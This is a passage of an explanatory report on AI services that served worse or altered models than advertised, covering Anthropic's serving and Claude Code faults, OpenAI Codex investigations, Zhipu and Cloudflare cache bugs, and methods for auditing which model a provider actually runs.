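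Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, especially ones not submitted as feedback. Engineers had an example to examine when a user pressed the "thumbs down" button or typed `/bug` in Claude Code, but only a description of the symptoms when a user complained on a forum.

Growing complaints from users led Anthropic to open the investigation. In *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, Anthropic credits "detailed community reports" with helping identify and isolate the faults. Complaints about Opus 3 also led the company to investigate that model, which it had not listed on September 9. But users could not have found the causes. They would have needed routing records to calculate that 0.8% of requests had been misrouted, and the sampling code to find the lost token.

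Anthropic's account changed during the investigation. On September 9, it described two faults and said it had rolled out a fix for each. In its September 17 postmortem, it described three faults and listed the routing fix as completed on September 16 on its own platform and September 18 on Bedrock. The Bedrock date is the day after the postmortem was published, so either the company was announcing a planned date or someone edited the page later. A provider's first confirmation can therefore be honest and still omit a fault that the provider hasn't yet separated from the others.

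### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

An earlier fault at OpenAI was much more obvious and much shorter. On the evening of February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began to produce nonsense, and users posted screenshots of it. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company announced an investigation at 23:40 UTC, marked the issue as identified seven minutes later, and was monitoring the service by 00:59. OpenAI did not explain the fault until a day later, so "identified" may mean only that staff had confirmed the problem.

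OpenAI blamed an optimisation to the user experience. The model chooses tokens by number, and it chose slightly wrong numbers, so it produced sequences of words that made no sense. This happened because the inference kernels, the small routines that do the model's arithmetic on a GPU, gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI didn't name the optimisation or the configurations, or say how many conversations were affected.

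Sources differ on when the fault was fixed. The status page lists ChatGPT as operating normally from 07:14 UTC on February 21, which is 2:14 a.m. in New York, but Gizmodo gives 11:14 a.m. Eastern time. By either account, OpenAI fixed the fault less than a day after it began investigating, whereas the Claude faults lasted weeks. Anthropic's output corruption also put wrong tokens into replies, but only occasionally and in otherwise sensible text, which is easier to mistake for normal variation than complete gibberish.

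Outages are a different kind of failure from bugs that change a model's output, though status pages may describe both in similar words. OpenAI (2024) traced a ChatGPT outage that June partly to a problem with its inference engine, but users got errors and empty replies, not worse answers. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a November 27 notice, concerns failed requests and doesn't mention quality. Counting every notice of "degraded performance" as a worse model would greatly overstate how often serving faults change what a model writes.

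### Cache faults at Zhipu and Cloudflare

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a later wave of quality complaints to changes in Claude Code and related products that did not affect the API. Two other investigations, both involving GLM models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, did find faults in serving, both in the KV cache, where the server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens.

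Large services often divide the work between two groups of machines. The prefill group reads the prompt and computes the cache, and the decode group uses the cache to write the reply. The cache has to move from the prefill group to the decode group, which needs confirmation that it has arrived. Memory is scarce, so the software reuses each block as soon as the request using it ends.

Users of Zhipu's GLM-5 reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex programming tasks. According to openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's technical post, Zhipu's engineers could not reproduce the failures in an ordinary test environment. The errors appeared only when the engineers imitated the live service and increased the load.

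The engineers then found a warning sign in speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation. A faster method guesses the next few tokens, and the main model accepts the guesses that match its own predictions. When the model accepted unusually few guesses, the text tended to be garbled because the cache didn't match the conversation. When it accepted nearly all of them, the text tended to be repetitive, since repetition is easy to predict. Zhipu now stops a reply if the average accepted run falls below 1.4 tokens after the first 128, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 96%. Outsiders can't use this method because providers don't normally return these statistics.

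The main cause was a timing conflict. When a request ended early, the decode machines could give its memory to another request while the prefill machines were still writing to it. Zhipu made the decode machines wait for confirmation that all writing had finished. It also fixed a separate fault that let the model read cached data before the data had fully loaded. A traeai summary of an article about the same post by the Chinese outlet QbitAI gives the same two causes. Rare characters came from a memory conflict at Zhipu and miscalculated probabilities at Anthropic, so they can prove that a fault exists without identifying it.

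Cloudflare's bug had more serious consequences, because some customers received text from other customers' requests. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes Cloudflare's report of October 26. Cloudflare hosted GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it had not developed, on its Workers AI service. Between August 27 and September 9, 2026, 155 replies may have contained other customers' text, all in response to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens.

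Cloudflare had configured the model to accept 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on its prefill machines had room for only 681,280. Its engineers knew about the gap and expected SGLang, the open-source program that ran the model, to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang did reject them internally and replaced each with a one-token placeholder, but the requests still went ahead. The prefill machines filled only one page of memory for each request, while the decode machines read all the pages reserved for the original prompt. Most of those pages still held remnants of earlier requests, and the customer got a fluent answer with no error message.

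Cloudflare's pre-launch tests had checked status codes and speed but not the content of the replies. Gadi Evron, a security researcher at Knostic, noticed the problem and reported it through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. Another SGLang user had reported the underlying error on July 6, but described it as nonsense output. The same replies can look like a broken model or a leak of private data, depending on whether the stray text is readable.

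Other hosts may well have had related faults without knowing it. SGLang's developers describe a class of errors, much like Zhipu's timing conflict, in which late writes from a cancelled request land in another request's cache. They say the problem affects default configurations going back to early 2025 that use separate prefill and decode servers with certain transfer software. SGLang can now compare checksums of the cache before and after the transfer, but this option is off by default because it adds work. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports, though, that the company's own optional cache validation reduced speed by less than 1% in tests on one model.

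### Does Anthropic lower quality when demand is high?

Many Claude users suspected in 2025 that Anthropic was deliberately saving computing power. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a user's blog post of September 9, pointed out that Anthropic had tightened its usage limits on August 28, while quality was poor. The blogger thought Anthropic had either rushed out the limits and then had to repair the damage, or lowered quality to manage load and lied about it. He asked for change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times.

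Anthropic has twice denied lowering model quality because of demand. On September 9, it wrote that it would "never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". In the postmortem, it wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The later statement drops "intentionally" but also drops "other factors". Neither statement rules out a permanent cost-saving change that engineers wrongly believed was harmless.

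The nature of the faults is the best support for the denial. Inserting Thai words or deleting the most probable token saves no computing power, and sending short requests to servers built for million-token prompts would be an unlikely way to save it. The faults also began on different dates and affected different models, which looks more like a series of bad deployments than a policy. The postmortem gave routing percentages, dates and a technical account that the compiler's developers could have contradicted. The admission also hurt the company. Willison, in *Anthropic*, a note on the postmortem, welcomed the detail but wrote that the company's reputation for reliable service had suffered notably.

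But this evidence concerns only one month. It can show that three faults were accidents, but not that Anthropic never lowered quality at other times, which the denial also covers. InfoQ (2025) reported as fact that heavy demand had caused none of the faults, but it was summarising Anthropic's account without testing it, so its report adds no independent evidence.

Anthropic had chosen approximate top-k because it was faster, and a performance optimisation caused the corrupted output. In its August notice about the Opus models, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), the company said it often makes changes to improve efficiency. These changes can accidentally make answers worse.

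Accidental faults can also vary with demand. The approximate top-k error appeared only at certain batch sizes, which usually vary with load, and Zhipu's errors appeared only under heavy load. A user who correctly notices that a model gets worse at busy times could therefore be seeing a bug rather than a deliberate downgrade.

An outsider could test part of Anthropic's claim by sending the same questions through the API at quiet and busy hours for several weeks, with the same settings each time. With 5,000 answers from each period and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be about 1.6 percentage points. A difference near zero would rule out a large daily drop on those questions during those weeks, though there could still be one in Claude's apps or for another model. A clear difference would contradict the literal wording of the postmortem, but it wouldn't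 show that it was intentional.

Checking intent would require internal access to Anthropic's routing rules and configuration history, which would show whether any rule uses current demand to decide which weights, numerical format or reasoning effort a customer gets. A provider can handle overload without such a rule. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that when a misconfigured experiment overwhelmed ChatGPT's servers in February 2025, the company turned away free users until capacity returned. Those users could see that the service had failed.

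## When was the surrounding software at fault rather than the model?

A coding agent can get worse while the API behind it stays the same, because the harness controls what each request contains. It sets the reasoning effort, the system prompt and how much of the earlier conversation is sent. A bad change to any of these can make the model's answers worse, but a tester who calls the API directly will find nothing wrong.

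On April 23, 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic blamed three changes to the product rather than the model. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the kit that developers use to build their own agents.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning erased on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
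| System prompt line limiting length | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic has confirmed all three changes. Its statement that the API was unaffected has no other source, though anyone who had saved API replies from February could have tested it. None of the changes was active between April 10 and 16, so they don't explain complaints from that week about up-to-date copies of Claude Code.

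### A lower default, announced in a dialog

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. According to Anthropic, medium effort did slightly worse in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) wrote that a dialog told users about the change and let them opt out.

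The lower default is a weaker case of divergence than the other two changes because of that notice and because users could see the setting and change it back. On Azure's copy of gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, customers who asked for high effort got medium without being told.

The notice didn't reach everyone. One user replied to Cherny that he had learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's analysis of the episode, even states that Anthropic never told users. A dialog also doesn't help when an agent runs unattended.

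Anthropic later added notices at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. They may have been satisfied or clicked past the notices. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort as the default. It wrote in its postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. The lower default deliberately gave up some quality for speed, so that statement is true only if "models" excludes the settings a product applies to them.

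### How the caching bug erased the model's reasons

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers cache the conversation but delete the cache after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns after a long break is charged for processing the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Cherny's extreme example of a 900,000-token session, in which a single message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

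On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would have the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. It was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so on every request for the rest of the session.

The invented session below shows the effect. For simplicity, each turn produces one block of reasoning (R1, R2 and so on), and the user takes a 70-minute break after the first turn.

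| Turn | User's request | Reasoning that should be sent | Reasoning sent with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up a slow import script | None yet | None yet |
| 2 | Add a progress bar | R1 | R1 |
| 3 | Write tests | R1, R2 | R2 |
| 4 | Simplify the script | R1, R2, R3 | R3 |

In turn 1, the model reasons in R1 that loading a whole file at once would exhaust the computer's memory, so it writes code that reads the file in batches. The clean-up on turn 2 removes nothing because R1 is the only block. But by turn 4, the model receives only R3, which is about the tests. It can still read the batching code but not the reason for it, so it may well remove the batches when the user asks for a simpler script.

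Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also forced the servers to process much of the conversation again, because a cache works only if the new request starts with the same text as the old one, and removing blocks changed that text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users reached their usage limits too quickly.

A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut its own costs and used latency as an excuse. The postmortem mentions latency in one place and the user's cost in another, and sending fewer uncached tokens would also have saved Anthropic computing power. But the bug increased the load on Anthropic's servers, so it is unlikely to have been deliberate.

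The bug went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid it, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic describes sessions left idle for over an hour as a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he wrote about the postmortem and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recent ones. Anthropic did not say what share of sessions the bug affected.

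Discarding old reasoning isn't always a fault. A Hacker News user, jumploops, logged the requests sent by OpenAI's Codex and found that it dropped the model's reasoning each time the user sent a new message. Someone from OpenAI told jumploops that this was expected. OpenAI's documentation also described the behaviour, so it wasn't a divergence from what was advertised.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

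Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic launched it on April 16, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing prompt lines one at a time. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line.

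Few users could have noticed a 3% loss. If that means three percentage points, a programmer who gave Claude Code 20 tasks a day would have seen about three extra failures in a working week. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or say how large it was.

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's unconfirmed claim that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Users can test a claim like this by recording the requests the harness sends, since it runs on their own machines.

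### What one developer's logs could measure

In early April, before the postmortem, a complaint appeared as issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo, the senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text of the analysis, which used the logs of another developer, Ben Vanik (2026). Vanik published the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

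Claude Code saves each session on the user's disk, including every file the model reads or edits. This client access let Vanik count 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. These are some of the results:

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
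| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The counts are strong evidence that the sessions had changed, but not that Anthropic's three changes caused it. Much of the earlier period came before Opus 4.6, which Cherny says launched on February 9. Vanik's work also changed, with one to three simultaneous sessions in February and five to ten or more in early March. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the second.

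The timing also fits Anthropic's explanation poorly. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, about two weeks before the first change in the postmortem. The logs end six days after the caching bug began and 15 days before Anthropic added the length limit, so they could show little of the bug's effect and none of the limit's. InfoQ nevertheless writes that the symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes.

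The logs were less informative about how much the model reasoned. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Claude Code's logs store the reasoning in an encrypted form, called a signature, that only Anthropic can decrypt. Any readable version the API returns is a summary. Vanik therefore estimated the length of the reasoning from the length of the signature. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 in the 7,146 blocks that contained both readable text and a signature. By this estimate, the median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month.

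Cherny did not dispute the fall. He attributed it partly to the lower effort default, which came too late to explain a change in February, and partly to "adaptive thinking", which was introduced with Opus 4.6 and lets the model set how long it reasons on each turn.

Between March 5 and 12, Anthropic also began hiding the reasoning text from users, and the analysis links this to the loss of quality. Cherny replied that only the display had changed. Vanik's estimates support him, since the median length was about 560 characters just before the text disappeared and 600 after.

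The data give little support to the analysis's suggestion that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. The median signature in the best hour of the day was 2.6 times as long as in the worst before the text was hidden, and 8.8 times as long afterwards. That increase disappears when two hours from the later period, which had only 13 and 50 blocks, are left out. Estimated reasoning was also longer during US working hours than outside them, the opposite of what users had suspected.

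| Claim in the analysis | Anthropic's account | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse in March | The postmortem agrees | Confirmed |
| The model was reasoning less | Lower default effort from March 4 | Confirmed for March |
| The decline began in mid-February | Adaptive thinking, according to Cherny; not in the postmortem | Measured in one developer's logs, cause unknown |
| Hidden reasoning was linked to the decline | Display change only, according to Cherny | Alleged |
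| Reasoning varied with server load | Not in the postmortem | Alleged, with weak support |

### Causes missing from the postmortem

About five hours after his first reply, Cherny described a problem that the postmortem doesn't list. A user had sent him five transcripts from sessions set to high effort. On the turns where the model invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, it had produced no reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to those turns. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off, which one user said made a huge difference. The user who sent the transcripts still got poor results.

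*Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that this may have been the caching bug as it appeared to users, but that is unlikely. The bug deleted earlier reasoning from the conversation, while Cherny's internal records showed turns on which the model had not reasoned at all. Cherny, an Anthropic employee, reported a plausible fourth cause based on five transcripts, but the company has neither confirmed it nor ruled it out.

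The same analysis describes a change in how long Anthropic's servers kept cached text. Sean Swanson, another user, examined 119,866 API calls and found that the lifetime was always one hour until March 5 and mostly five minutes from March 8. An Anthropic employee said that the shorter lifetime was intentional. The developer later attributed the change to the caching bug described in the postmortem, but that bug began on March 26. Two separate changes probably used up people's allowances that month.

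### OpenAI's search for a single cause

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints half a year earlier. Users reported that Codex had become worse around the launch of its gpt-5-codex model on September 15, 2025, although OpenAI's own metrics showed no decline. On October 31, Codex lead Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) that his team had found several small faults but no conclusive evidence of a large one.

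The team moved all OpenAI employees to the set-up that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. A small group then spent a week testing hypotheses.

| Suspected cause | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI removed |
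| Compaction, which summarises a long conversation to free up space | Performance fell with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions used it |
| File editing | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted and recreated the file |
| Delays | No general slowdown, but the model retried some tasks with ever longer time limits |
| Constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens the model can choose | A bug made some answers switch language midway, in under 0.25% of sessions |
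| Request encoding | Two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, with no effect on performance |
| Program version, web search, prompt changes | No loss of quality |

OpenAI has confirmed these faults. The hardware and sampling problems were in the serving systems, so not everything Codex users noticed came from the harness. Ruling out a larger cause is harder. For example, the team looked for patterns in how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, but people may keep using a tool after it gets worse.

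The investigation missed at least one fault, which an outside developer found in January 2026. Fitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that Codex runs tools such as Python as separate programs, which should inherit the user's settings. From version 0.43.0, released on October 1, 2025, a security routine deleted the settings that tell programs where to find certain libraries. The programs still ran, but used slower code. In Fitch's test, the fix cut the time for a numerical calculation from 2.71 seconds to 0.239 seconds, a factor of 11. He also claims slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that should have run on a GPU, but gives no timings.

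Fitch reported the cause on January 8, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day and credited him in the release notes. This confirms the fault, but the size of the slowdowns is Fitch's own measurement. The fault had been in released versions for about 100 days. The routine ran before any logging began and caused problems only on machines with certain library layouts. Fitch needed only client access to expose the fault, because he could print the same settings inside and outside Codex and compare them.

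This fault slowed the tools, not the model. It appeared two weeks after the launch that users had complained about, so it can't explain the first complaints. Because the delay occurred on users' machines, it may explain some later reports of slow tasks that didn't appear in OpenAI's records.

### GPT-5.5 and the 516-token replies

On May 15, 2026, Sottiaux wrote on X that his team was looking into reports of GPT-5.5 performing worse for some Codex users. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that he announced the next day that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain this degradation" over roughly the previous 48 hours. The faults are confirmed, but OpenAI published no details about them, and "could" leaves open whether they caused the complaints. aiscroll's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints* describes another wave of complaints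 on May 21 and 22.

In late June, a user called vguptaa45 filed issue 30364 in Codex's repository with more specific evidence. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) reports that the user searched 390,195 responses in local logs and found 3,363 in which the model used exactly 516 reasoning tokens. The article gives rates of 44.0% for GPT-5.5, 19.8% for GPT-5.4 and 0.34% for GPT-5.2.

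The 44% for GPT-5.5 and the article's 1.3% for the other models combined probably cover only responses with a certain minimum of reasoning. They can't be shares of all responses, because there would then be more than 5,000 such cases, not 3,363. Across the whole collection, 0.9% of responses stopped at 516.

The cluster at 516 tokens is unlikely to be chance. Replies also bunched at 1,034 and 1,552 tokens, and the three numbers are evenly spaced, 518 apart, which suggests that the software allots reasoning in fixed steps. Another user ran one hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at 516 tokens and gave wrong answers, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and gave right ones. If length and correctness were unrelated, the chance that the four wrong answers would all fall on the four short runs would be 1 in 210.

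Those runs show the clustering but not why the model stopped. OpenAI's servers may have cut the reasoning off, or the model may have misjudged the problem as easy. Users reported that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt helped, which fits a misjudgement better than a fixed cut-off. OpenAI had given no official explanation by July 9, and vguptaa45 did not claim to have proved hidden truncation.

Token counts were enough for this analysis, but providers control what else the logs contain. A user in the forum thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* reported that on July 9 Codex stopped showing summaries of the model's reasoning, although the paid API still returned them.

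### How often were the complaints right?

| Complaint | Was something wrong? | Did users find the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code less intelligent and forgetful, spring 2026 | Yes, confirmed | The lower effort, but not the caching bug or the length limit |
| Codex in decline, autumn 2025 | Small faults confirmed, no large one found | No |
| Codex tools slow on some machines | Yes, confirmed | Yes, Fitch did |
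| GPT-5.5 worse in Codex, May 2026 | Yes, confirmed | Unknown, as OpenAI gave no details |
| GPT-5.5 stopping at 516 reasoning tokens | Measured by users | Not established |

Every time a provider published its findings, users had been at least partly right. This record overstates how often users are right, because providers rarely publish postmortems on complaints that prove unfounded. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that in late 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly.

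Complaints are so common that a surge of them is weak evidence of a new fault. Suppose the chance of a fault in a given month is 20%, and complaints surge in nine out of ten months with a fault and six out of ten without one. A surge then raises the chance of a fault to only 27%. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first could hardly distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. LeadDev points out that seven weeks passed between the first change and the postmortem, and Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

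Users of the same product can have opposite experiences. The person who started the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* admitted having no solid evidence. One user replied to complain of wasteful, repeated edits, while another reported "no degradation at all". Both could be right if a fault affected only some accounts or ways of working. Users' own set-ups also change. OpenAI found that Codex customers were connecting more and more external tools, and advised them to keep their set-ups minimal.

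Users are better at noticing a problem than at guessing its cause. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports speculation that Anthropic was saving money, but the postmortem traced the forgetfulness to a bug that increased costs. When Codex users complained that their usage limits ran out too fast, OpenAI saw no wider problem but traced some complaints to fraud-prevention software that had wrongly restricted certain accounts.

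The most useful complaints gave engineers something to trace. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. After OpenAI engineers found the sampling bug, they could match it to users' reports of answers that switched language midway, even though the bug affected fewer than one session in 400.

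## Which divergences would these checks miss?

Users noticed most of the confirmed faults because the answers became visibly worse. Swapping a model for a close copy might cause no visible decline. In April 2025, Cai and colleagues treated detecting such a swap as a two-sample problem, in which an auditor uses the replies to decide whether the advertised and served models would give every possible reply the same probability.

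The researchers considered a provider that quantizes the model, substitutes a smaller one or goes back to an older version. The provider might do this for only some requests, or serve the advertised model only on known benchmarks. Quantization was very hard to detect from text. A classifier trained on the replies did little better than chance at distinguishing a model from its quantized copy. Asking the model its name can't distinguish them either, because both learned the same answer. Benchmarks were hardly better, since the large Llama 3 lost so little accuracy on MMLU when quantized to 8 bits. The MMD test detected substitution less reliably when the provider mixed genuine replies with the substitute's.

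Those results date from early 2025. Newer text-based tests such as IRIS, API-TAIL and Chauvin and colleagues' B3IT cost less to run or produce fewer false positives, but they still miss some closely related models and some substitutions that happen rarely.

### What log-probabilities add

A reply shows which token the model picked, while log-probabilities also show how close the other candidates came. Suppose an auditor sends the words "The meeting is on" to a trusted reference and to two hosts, and gets these invented values:

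| Next token | Reference | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | −0.92 (40%) | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| "Tuesday" | −1.20 (30%) | −1.19 | −1.35 |
| "Friday" | −1.61 (20%) | −1.62 | −1.75 |

Host A's values differ from the reference by 0.01 on average, and host B's by 0.14. If the auditor's own copies of the model differ by up to 0.03 from one GPU to another, host A passes and host B is worth investigating. Host B gives "Monday" a probability of about 45% instead of 40%. Detecting that difference from the text alone would take roughly 1,500 replies from each service.

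Because of rounding, the auditor can't demand identical values, and it is hard to say how much difference to allow. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared the token probabilities of a high-precision reference with those of models run as a host would run them. It measured the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to make the two distributions equal. The table shows how often this distance exceeded 0.1, or ten percentage points.

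| What the server ran | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised 16-bit model | 0.017% | 0.17% |
| An 8-bit copy | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| A smaller model of the same family | 11% | 28% |

When served honestly, the Qwen model exceeded the limit ten times as often as the Llama model. An auditor who tolerated a rate of 0.1% for both would clear an honest Llama host but accuse an honest Qwen host, so each model needs its own tolerance. The 8-bit copies are easy to detect from these totals but much harder to detect from a single reply. When the threshold was set so that fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies from an honest host should cross it, the test flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of replies from 8-bit copies, depending on the model and the questions. Guo and colleagues estimated that false-alarm rate by fitting a curve because they had only a few thousand requests to test.

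Text can be nearly as informative if the auditor knows the random seed the provider sampled with. A reference model using the same seed should then pick the same token except where candidates are almost tied. *DiFR* (2025) reports that this method separates 4-bit copies from originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But it requires the provider to share its seed and sampling procedure, which ordinary APIs don't disclose.

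### Watching a service's log-probabilities over time

Before B3IT, the same group developed a very cheap monitor that uses log-probabilities, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Every hour, it sends the single letter "x" and requests one token back. It averages each candidate token's log-probability over many requests and tests whether the averages have changed.

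They compared the method with two others on 290 altered copies of five small models, with the same scoring as in the B3IT trials, where guessing gets 50%:

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 87.8% | $332 |
| MMD test | 67.0% | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, so the main reason to use log-probabilities instead of a benchmark is their lower cost. The monitor could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning but was much worse at detecting LoRA, a common form that trains a small add-on to the weights. In one of the models, a step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

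The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. The causes of the changes are unknown, and some may be harmless. For example, the text of the tokens returned by Chutes changed once while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial tokenizer change.

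The live monitor was also far less sensitive than the laboratory version. To avoid false alarms, it reported a change only if the average log-probability moved by more than 1.0, which is enough to turn a probability of 10% into 27% or 3.7%. It would have missed Host B in the example above, which shifted by 0.14. The 37 changes are therefore probably an undercount, and the monitor could have missed a move to 8-bit weights.

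Most services don't provide log-probabilities. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered a test request in 2025, 164 (23%) returned them. These included all of xAI's available models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many copies of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral models. Fireworks and Azure returned five values per token, xAI eight, and the others 20. Availability can change quickly. Nebius returned none in Cai and colleagues' survey of March 2025, yet Chauvin and colleagues were tracking 36 of its endpoints later that year. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. That would raise the cost of the hourly check from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year. These figures are more than a year old, so an auditor should check each endpoint before relying on them.

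### Hardware attestation

Cai and colleagues concluded that text and log-probabilities weren't enough and turned to secure hardware. When a server with a secure processor starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, which is a short string that changes if even one bit of that software changes. The processor signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with the expected one. For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the expected hash from the published weights and an open-source serving program.

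A valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software. It can be tied to a particular reply only if the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the secure machine. Otherwise, a different machine could have produced the reply. The customer must also trust the manufacturer, and trust that the provider, who physically controls the server, hasn't extracted the key.

Anything outside the measured software stays unverified. A gateway could add a system prompt before the request reaches the secure machine, and a router could send some customers' requests to other machines. A provider can include the prompt and the routing rules in the measurement, but customers need to know what they contain, because a hash of a secret prompt shows only that the prompt hasn't changed.

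Faulty software also passes attestation if it is the expected software. In August 2025, code that Anthropic had deliberately deployed sometimes made Claude drop the most likely next token. The software's hash would have matched the expected one throughout, as would the hash of the vLLM release that mishandled Kimi K2's chat template. Changes in the hash would still have shown customers exactly when the software changed.

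Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is a large public service that works on this principle. Apple publishes the software images its servers run, and a user's device sends a request only to a server that can attest to running one of them. Apple built the system to protect users' data rather than to prove which model answers.

The published estimates of overhead vary with the set-up. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chip. They add that only certain Nvidia hardware supports attestation on the GPU, so companies that use Google's or Amazon's chips would have to redesign their systems at great expense. Anthropic serves Claude on both companies' chips. Purely cryptographic proofs need no special chip but are far slower. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes several minutes.

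*IMMACULATE* reduces the computation needed by requiring proof for only a few requests. The provider publishes a hash of its weights, and with each reply it sends a hash of the values behind its token choices. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, then reveals its identity and asks for proof. The provider must then repeat the calculation at high precision inside a secure CPU. In the prototype, this took 400 to 900 times as long as normal generation, but so few requests needed it that the provider lost at most about 1% of its capacity.

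If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test flags only 1% of the bad replies, the formula used for IRIS gives about 3,000 as the number of requests that must be audited for a 95% chance of at least one detection. A large service could easily audit that many. But the provider has to agree to install the system, and the providers with the most to hide are the least likely to agree.

### Changes that affect only some requests

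Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer would save little money. This assumption is reasonable for quantization but doesn't fit the Grok instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump, which saved no money and affected only people who asked about misinformation.

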